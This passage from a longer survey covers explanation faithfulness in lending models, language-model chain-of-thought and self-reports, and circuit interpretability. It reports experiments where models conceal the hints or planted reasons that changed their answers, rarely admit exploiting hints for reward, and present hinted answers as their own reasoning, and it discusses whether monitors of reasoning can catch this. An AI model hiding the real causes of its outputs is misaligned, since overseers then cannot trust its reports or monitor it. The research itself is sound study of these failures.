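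The choice matters in lending, because American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values, a method that divides the combined effect of several factors among them. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to a risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries.

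Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, and recalculating the reasons would produce the same two every time. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but the notice might then omit two factors that are each enough to trigger a penalty.

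## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model generates its own self-explanations, whereas feature attributions come from a separate method. The way the model generates these explanations can make them stable whether or not they are faithful.

### How a wrong account stays the same

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model writes a likely continuation of the text that contains the question and the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this process uses no information about how the model arrived at the answer. If so, the model can only find a good justification, as an outsider would.

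Let $q$ be the facts that a reader would expect to matter, such as a job applicant's experience, and let $u$ be anything else that influences the model, such as the applicant's name. The answer is $f(q, u)$. A model that justifies its answers in this way gives the explanation

$$E = h\big(q, f(q, u)\big),$$

where $h$ selects the most natural justification for that answer. Rewording the application changes neither $q$ nor $u$. Unless the wording itself affects the answer, the model will give the same answer and the same justification. A different name may reverse the answer, but the model will then justify the new answer from the same facts. Claude Sonnet 4 did something similar when it used the same debt ratio to justify opposite decisions on two loan applications.

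Real models don't fit this formula exactly, because they sometimes do mention the name or the religion. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that models' explanations improved predictions of their behaviour, which probably would not have happened if the explanations contained only what an outsider could work out. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own reasoning, but they often justify an answer without using it.

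Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, created cases in which they knew the cause of a model's answer. They worked with three reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. Across 50 questions of this kind, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists before the insertion and in 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the type of reason.

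The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. Only 1% to 18% of replies mentioned the extreme reason, and 14% to 71% mentioned the mild one. The other replies gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Missing information can't fully explain this, because some replies accurately described the inserted text. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question about every list, including the 44% that still contained the item despite a mild reason. Excluding those lists could raise its disclosure rate for mild reasons from 35% to as much as 63%.

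### Planted hints

Researchers have planted causes in this way since at least 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to the questions they gave language models. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe two of the cues: a suggested answer and a set of worked examples in which the answer was always (A). The cues changed the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for the new answers in their chains of thought.

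Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise such a cue, in which case nobody should expect it to mention the cue. That is a good reason not to call the model dishonest. But the model's explanation still leaves out something that changed the answer, so it is not fully faithful by a causal definition.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic researchers ran on reasoning models in 2025. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion and an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily more faithful. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned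 doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve models whose weights are publicly available, and found disclosure rates from 40% to 90%. The low rates reported in 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. But the rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as a disclosure and on which text they read. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints in the form of a user's suggestion, some methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answers would miss most of the disclosures.

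Planting a hint can reveal an omission that rewording cannot, because it changes the unmentioned cause.

### Editing the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so a researcher can edit it and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in four ways with a large Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

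In one experiment, researchers cut each chain of thought short after every sentence and asked for the final answer. The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. If the answer is settled before the reasoning starts, the reasoning is *post hoc*. It may still be accurate, since a model could reach an answer immediately and then correctly describe how it did so. A chain that influences the answer may also be unfaithful, because a hint may influence what the model writes in the chain without being mentioned there.

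The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's chain of thought. One question said that 30% of an imaginary population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model continued from the altered figure, calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and chose a different option. A changed answer like this shows that the model used the text, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the chain of thought or may have noticed the mistake and worked around it. Parcalabescu and Frank add that on most of these tasks the chain of thought hardly improved accuracy, so the model could often have answered from the question alone.

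Lanham and colleagues tested whether the wording of a model's chain of thought carried hidden information. They had another model paraphrase the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model then continued from the paraphrase. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of the chain probably didn't come from information encoded in its phrasing. But this doesn't show that the model used the chain's content, since paraphrasing wouldn't affect a model that ignored its chain.

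Finally, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots to test whether the model benefited merely from having more text to process. Accuracy did not improve. They stress that they had no independent way to know how the model actually reasoned. Each test can provide evidence against one kind of unfaithfulness, but they don't know whether their tests covered every kind.

Larger models depended less on their chains of reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion, perhaps because the larger model could answer without the chain. Larger models may still be better at identifying what their answers depend on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and larger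 models were consistently better at it.

### When hiding a cause takes computation

A model can easily leave a hint out of its chain of thought when the hint gives it the answer directly. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is harder when following the hint requires a calculation that the model can do only by writing out the steps, because a reader can then see those steps in the chain of thought. They tested the argument on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test with eleven models from six families.

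They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the question's metadata. A complex hint gave a rule for calculating the wrong answer. For instance, if the letters stand for numbers starting with A = 0, the rule might be

$$(X + D) \bmod 4 = (23 + 3) \bmod 4 = 2,$$

which points to option C. The researchers measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when there was no hint.

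With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, although it received a different type of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

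These results support the argument but don't prove that the models were unable to hide the hint. Some may have failed to solve it, or been less likely to follow it once they had to reason about it. Dhoot and colleagues also tried five types of complex hint and measured how much each model needed to write to solve them. Even when a model could solve a hint without writing anything, it often wrote out the steps. For every combination of model and hint type, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it was at most 30%. The models therefore disclosed more than they had to, though different training might remove that tendency.

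Dhoot and colleagues saw signs of this in successive versions of one model, OLMo-3, which they tested with simple hints. After training on worked examples, the model often described the conflict between its own calculation and the hinted answer, then gave the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present the argument as its own.

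A name or a sentence about religion can influence a model without the model writing out a calculation, so the need for computation does little to keep explanations faithful in cases like the job applications and loans.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. Each test changes some text and compares what the model writes before and after, without examining how the model produced the answer or the explanation. A model could use one set of internal parts to answer and another to explain, and still produce answers and explanations that match. They conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

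Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, give a very simple case of consistent reasoning that may or may not be faithful. They trained small language models to do arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. A typical chain is

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96.$$

The chain is the same whether a model gets 96 by using the middle step or ignores that step and calculates the result directly from the first expression. To find out which the model does, the researchers replace the 18 with a random number. If they replace it with 50, a model that uses the middle step will answer 31, while a model that ignores it will still answer 96. Their models learned to use the middle step when the training examples contained few errors, but learned to ignore it when errors in that step became common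 enough.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on eleven language models. For five of these tests, the table shows the percentage of examples that passed when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Change | The example passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a wrong answer | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the suggestion | 1% | 100% |
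| Paraphrase the chain of thought | The answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |
| Cut the chain short | The answer changes | 53% | 0% |
| Insert a mistake | The answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Replace the chain with dots | The answer changes | 57% | 0% |

GPT-2 is a weak model from 2019, and its answers here were hardly better than guesses. None of the edits changed its answers, so it gets a perfect score on every test where the answer should stay the same and zero on every test where it should change. Its perfect score for paraphrasing shows only that the paraphrases made no difference.

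As an alternative, Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with the parts that influence the explanation. It uses Shapley values to give each piece of the input a contribution $\phi_j$ to the answer, and divides by the total size of the contributions:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

It does the same for every word of the explanation and averages the results. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, which is 1 if they have the same proportions. Suppose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. The score is 1 if they contribute the same amounts to the explanation, and about 0.46 if they contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

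On the task in the table, the average scores for explanations written after the answer were between −0.11 and 0.18, so the models used the input quite differently when answering and when explaining. CC-SHAP's results also varied less than those of the other tests when the researchers repeated them. Even when a model worded its explanation differently, the input's contributions hardly changed.

Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency. A screening model might reject an applicant because of her name and then begin its explanation with "Ms Williams lacks experience". The name would contribute to both the decision and the explanation, which would raise the CC-SHAP score, but the explanation would not cite the name as a reason.

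The argument is most convincing if a faithful explanation has to match the model's internal workings. If the explanation only has to imply correctly how the output would change, a researcher can test it from outside by changing the claimed cause and observing the output. Checking whether two outputs agree is not such a test.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, require both consistency and causal influence. They collected 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law. For each one, they had a language model write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They put this argument at the start of the tested model's chain of thought and let the model continue. Let $o$ be the model's original output and $o'$ its output after the insertion. The model's reasoning counts as faithful if

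$$\chi(o) = 1, \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o, o') = 1.$$

Here $\chi$ is 1 if the reasoning, the explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if the model's output identifies exactly where and why the conclusion changed. The other condition, $\kappa = 1$, holds if the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer.

Han and colleagues tested twelve openly available models and counted 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion, for example when a model accepted the inserted flawed argument in its chain of thought and then gave a different answer without comment. Models did worst on code and mathematics, where 24% and 28% of outputs counted as faithful, and best on law, with 70%. Accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness after the researchers adjusted for differences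 between models and tasks.

The definition is too strict in one respect. Suppose a model reads the flawed argument, explains what is wrong with it and keeps its original answer. Neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, so $\kappa = 0$ and the output counts as unfaithful, even though the model may have described its reasoning accurately. Han and colleagues found that a lack of causal influence was less common than inconsistency, so such cases probably don't account for most of the 49.7%.

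### Invariance to irrelevant cues

In these experiments, a faithful explanation should usually change when the planted cause does. But when Tapwal and colleagues varied the labels shown to five fairly small language models judging summaries, the explanations should have stayed the same. Many of the pairs were two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have won. The researchers showed the judges correct labels, swapped labels, or swapped labels that were then corrected.

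With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the researchers corrected the labels. With another prompt, they had to write notes with quotations before scoring and could not revise the notes afterwards, and they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

The judges also rewrote their explanations when swapping the labels did not change their verdict. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance between the old and new explanations of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical. These figures are questionable because, by their formula, two unrelated texts should score about 0.5. On a separate measure that is easier to interpret, the rewritten explanations fitted the misleading labels about 43% of the time for one judge and 25% to 35% for another, but at most about 10% for the other three.

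More reasoning did not always help. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges given the ordinary prompt shifted 4 to 11 percentage points towards the padded version. Judges told to reason about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency shifted 9 to 14 points, and more often praised the effects of the padding in their explanations.

Tapwal and colleagues call invariance to such cues necessary but not sufficient. A judge that always declared a tie and always gave the same reason would be perfectly invariant. The judges moved partway toward this behavior under the prompt with fixed notes, declaring a tie for 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs, compared with almost none under the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right verdict for equivalent summaries, but a judge could reach it without using the evidence in its notes.

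### Reports of relief

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Stefan Szeider tested how a misleading description affects models' reports about their own states. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. The models did not know the task was impossible. At every step, they had to describe their current state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

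In one condition, the models could also use a tool that supposedly cleared their internal caches and returned them to a neutral state. Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain". In fact the tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. In a control condition, the models had a tool that reported that the system was working normally. Szeider ran each condition ten times per model and compared the ratings at the step when a model used a tool and at its next step.

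| Model | Average change after the relief tool | Average change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

In one case, Gemini went from "stuck" (rated 6) to "ready to continue" (rated 4). Claude's average rating was still more than a point lower five steps after it used the tool. Nothing about the task had improved, and none of the runs succeeded.

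The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have used the relief tool when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The neutral tool is a partial check on this, but Claude used it only 10 times and Gemini only 11. The difference between the two tools was statistically significant for Claude and Gemini, borderline for Grok and not significant for GPT-5.1.

Szeider then varied the tool's description and its reply separately. With the original description of relief and a more neutral reply, the drop was about the same as before. With a plainer description and the original reply, the drop was smaller for Claude and Grok, absent for GPT-5.1 and about the same for Gemini. However, the plainer description was not entirely neutral, because it still offered a "fresh start".

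The models may have taken the description as an instruction to report relief. To check, Szeider told them to rate only their progress on the task and to ignore any language about strain or returning to baseline. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell.

Failing this test is informative because the task stayed the same. A description of relief should not have lowered the ratings if they measured how the task was going. An overseer who took the lower ratings as a sign of progress would have been wrong every time. Szeider suggests a similar test for reports of confidence, in which a model uses a tool that supposedly improves its calibration but does nothing.

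Passing would show much less, since a model that always reported a rating of 4 would pass. GPT-5.1 came closest to passing, but Szeider attributes this to its low ratings, which averaged about 2 when it used the relief tool and so could not fall much further. Its steadier reports are not evidence that it described its state more accurately.

Failing also doesn't prove the reports were false, because the description may have changed the state the model was reporting. Szeider compares this to a patient who takes a sugar pill and feels less pain. The pill contains no medicine, but the patient's report of less pain is true. The models' ratings would then be faithful reports of an internal state that a few words can manipulate, though they would still be useless for judging progress on the task. A researcher would have to look inside the model to find out whether that state changed or only the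 report did.

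## Explanations in terms of internal circuits

A circuit explanation is a claim about the inside of a network, so researchers can test it by setting any activation to any value and recording the effect on the output. This is a much more direct test than rewording a question, but several conflicting circuits can still pass it.

### Finding and testing a circuit

Most language models are built from attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. A circuit is a selection of these parts and their connections. *Activation patching* is the standard way to test whether a part belongs in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. For example, the model might read "Mary and John went out. John gave flowers to" and correctly continue with "Mary".

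1. The researcher runs the model on this sentence and saves its activations.
2. The researcher runs it on a corrupted sentence with other names, such as "Gary and Nora went out. Naomi gave flowers to".
3. The researcher runs the corrupted sentence again, but replaces one part's activations with those saved from the original sentence.

Let $g$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The share of the original behaviour that the part restores is

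$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $g$ is 3 for the original sentence, 0 for the corrupted one and 2.4 after patching, the part restores 80% of the behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on the part, the researcher puts the part's activations from the corrupted run into the original run.

To test a whole circuit, researchers replace all activations outside it and check whether the model still answers "Mary". Replacing activations to remove their information is called *ablation*. The replacements may be zeros, averages over many sentences, or activations from a corrupted sentence. Programs such as ACDC automate the search for circuits by removing, one by one, the connections whose ablation hardly changes the output.

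### Matching a network to an algorithm

After finding the parts of a circuit, a researcher still has to explain what they compute. *Causal abstraction* tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher matches each intermediate step of the algorithm with some of the network's activations. The algorithm is a correct abstraction if changing a step's value always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations.

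In one task researchers use to test such explanations, a network is given two pairs of items and must decide whether both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. For the input circle, circle, square, square, both pairs match, so the answer is yes. For circle, star, square, square, the first pair doesn't match. An *interchange intervention* takes the value of "the first pair matches" from the second input and puts it into the run on the first input. The algorithm now has one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so it answers no. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly hold this value, and checks whether the network also answers no.

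*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the two agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

Swaps like this change the claimed cause, which for a circuit explanation is something inside the model.

### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a very small example to show why these interventions matter. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1:

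$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

There are four candidate circuits: neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both. To test a circuit, we set every node outside it to 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever $X = 1$. The other three always give the right output.

Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the correct circuit, which contains both nodes, and leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping the two nodes leaves the model unchanged.

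Setting one node to 1 while the input is 0 distinguishes the candidate circuits, because a circuit that leaves out a node implies that setting that node has no effect.

| Test | Model's output | Circuit $A$ | Circuit $B$ | Circuit $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

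Only the circuit with both nodes is right in every row. Setting $A$ to 1 is an interchange intervention, because it gives $A$ the value it would have had if the input were 1. The example is easy because we know in advance which interventions to try. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only for some inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal it.

### Many explanations that pass

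In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

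The researchers first ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in these 85 circuits as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. These explanations did not have to pass an interchange test, so many might be as easy to eliminate as circuit $A$ in the two-node example.

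In a second search, the researchers did use interchange interventions, trying to match the steps of two XOR algorithms to groups of neurons. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including matches for both algorithms. So the test that identifies the right circuit in the two-node example doesn't always leave a single explanation.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least for up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

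These networks are far simpler than a language model, and their task has so few possible inputs that an experimenter has little with which to tell explanations apart. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

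### When several descriptions are true

Finding several explanations is not a problem if they are all true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that mechanisms exist at many levels, none of them uniquely correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly accepts that one circuit can have several interpretations at different levels of abstraction.

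This reply works when one description is a more detailed version of another. For example, if a model continues "A B C D … A B C" with "D", one description is that it copies what followed the same sequence earlier. A more detailed description is that some attention heads record which token came before each position, and others use this record to find the earlier sequence and copy the token that followed it. Both can be true, and which is more useful depends on how much detail the question needs, as in the debate over proportionality.

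The reply fails when two explanations at the same level imply different results for the same intervention. For example, "the model uses only $A$" and "the model uses only $B$" imply different results when we set $B$ to 1. Both claims are false in the two-node example, but "$A$ is enough to produce the output" and "$B$ is enough to produce the output" are both true. So whether two circuits conflict depends on whether they are meant to show what is enough for the behaviour or everything the model uses. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and level of detail but name different algorithms or locations. Some of their 159 matches may still be compatible, since a network can compute the same value in two places.

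Bayat Makou and colleagues found a real case in which different circuits seem to share one mechanism. They studied the copying task above in five Pythia language models, using four sets of words grouped by frequency, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth, mixed set. They ran ACDC three times for each model and set of words, which gave 75 circuits that looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits for the same set of words shared only 38% of their combined connections, and two circuits for different sets shared 37%.

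Yet circuits found with words from one frequency band usually worked well on words from the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also indicated that the model represented both in the same way. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the rules.

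The circuits support the more general claim about how the models copy. The differences between them do not show that the models copy rare and common words by different methods, and none of the 75 circuits is the only set of connections that can do the copying.

### Findings that change with the method

Researchers can also reach different conclusions about a circuit because they test it in different ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues changed details of the test, such as whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, and whether to replace activations with averages or with activations from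 another sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a higher score than averaging first. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found that a lenient test, which restores all the outgoing connections of every part in the circuit, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

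Part of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model built by hand to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys that information and breaks the model, but replacing them with activations from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether working out the position is part of the task. Three search programs had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit, but all three found it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same kind of ablation that the programs used.

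*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) concludes that circuits depend on both the model and the procedure used to find them. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the procedure matters. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write compatible accounts of the same model.

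The study used GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task. Mahale varied seven choices: the search method, the type of ablation, the corrupted sentences, the measure of success, the threshold for including connections, the form of the prompt and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers dominated. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

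| Pairs of analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common conclusion, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that a large circuit mainly in the early layers was responsible, followed by a small circuit mainly in the late layers, from 28.5%. Little of the disagreement came from the random sampling of prompts, so repeating the study and changing only the prompts would not have revealed most of it.

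The 73.2% figure overstates the conflict because it counts a circuit of ten connections and one of ten thousand as competing explanations of the same thing. The statements about early layers came mostly from large circuits and those about late layers mostly from small ones, and a large circuit may contain a small one. The 27.1% figure is fairer. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the search did better than chance, but not by enough for two analysts to count on agreeing.

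Mahale also considers whether the circuits might be different versions of one mechanism, as in the copying task. If so, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences, but they agreed on only 60%, hardly more than their separate success rates would produce by chance. This counts against a shared mechanism, but the smallest circuits completed only about half the sentences correctly, so they can't show much about how the model performs the task. The study also covers only one model, task and software library.

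### Findings that hold because every test misses the same thing

Analysts can agree because all their methods have the same blind spot, and they then miss the warning that different results would have given them. Philosophers who study robustness analysis know this problem from other scientific methods.

Suppose ten analysts study the two-node model by setting one node at a time to 0. Switching off $A$ never changes the output, because $B$ still copies the input, and switching off $B$ never changes it either. However the analysts vary the inputs, the sample size and the measure of success, they will all conclude that neither node matters. Switching off both nodes together would prove them wrong. Language models have similar backups. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that when researchers disable an important attention head, other heads can compensate by contributing more.

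Interchange interventions can also fail to distinguish between competing explanations. A network may spread one value over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations, make the swap, and then transform them back. They train this transformation, called an *alignment map*, to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. The map is normally linear, roughly a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task can be matched to every network that solves the task. A perfect score then provides no evidence for one algorithm over another.

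The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on Pythia models with random weights. These models could not complete sentences with the right name, but the interchange accuracy for a simple name-completion algorithm was still 100%. This is probably because a flexible map can itself compute much of what the network is supposed to compute.

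With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. But restricting the maps to linear ones is safe only if networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Linear maps may therefore miss an algorithm that the network uses, but allowing more flexible maps risks finding one that it doesn't use.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every method on a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent signs of emotion-related brain activity using a standard analysis. The equivalent for a network is to randomise its weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test heatmaps. One test in the paper used simple classifiers trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using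 the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT. This check would also expose Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps. It can't help us choose between explanations such as circuits $A$ and $B$ when the network does have the mechanism.

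### Statistical guarantees

In July 2026, a proposal addressed a more ordinary weakness of these tests, which is that researchers often report one score from a limited sample without saying how uncertain it is. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks them to state in advance which inputs and interventions a claim covers. The true score $\theta$ is then the average over that whole population, and researchers estimate it from a random sample. If each test gives a result between 0 and 1 and the number of tests $n$ is fixed beforehand, the sample average $\hat\theta$ satisfies

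$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.04.

This formula doesn't apply if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they like them. Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers check, and a way to focus tests on likely failures without biasing the estimate. A version that uses low variation in the results needs far fewer tests. For a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, 102 tests were enough to certify that the circuit restores at least 90% of the name-completion behaviour on average.

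A circuit of only three heads passed the same standard after 110 tests. The guarantee shows that each circuit achieves its score, but not which heads the model uses. It also covers only the chosen interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original in 99% of tests when each of these neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

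Asiaee says that the method solves estimation but not identification, which is the question of whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. In the two-node example, 1,000 tests on ordinary inputs would certify with 95% confidence that circuit $A$ gives the right output at least 95% of the time. Circuit $A$ would still be wrong whenever someone set $B$ to 1 while the input was 0.

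## Tests that change the claimed cause

The most direct way to check an explanation of a model's output is to change the factor it cites and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Researchers can do this for a circuit by setting its activations. When an explanation cites something in the input, such as an applicant's debts, they have to edit the input, and it is hard to change one fact without changing others.

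### A three-part test

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant whose debt repayments take up 47% of her income, and its explanation is that this debt ratio is too high. An auditor can change the wording of the application, the ratio, or facts that the explanation doesn't mention.

| What the auditor changes | If the model still refuses | If the model now accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | The phrases that were replaced did not decide the case | Wording matters, so the explanation is incomplete |
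| The ratio, lowered to 0.35, with everything else the same | The explanation is wrong, unless another cause was also enough for a refusal | The ratio was a cause of the refusal |
| Other facts, such as religion or postcode, with the ratio still 0.47 | Those facts made no difference to this applicant | The explanation leaves out a cause |

In the notation used earlier, $f(x)$ is the decision, $g$ is a rewording, $C$ is the claimed cause and $\hat{y}(c)$ is the decision that the explanation implies when $C$ has the value $c$. Let $U$ be a possible unmentioned cause. An explanation passes if

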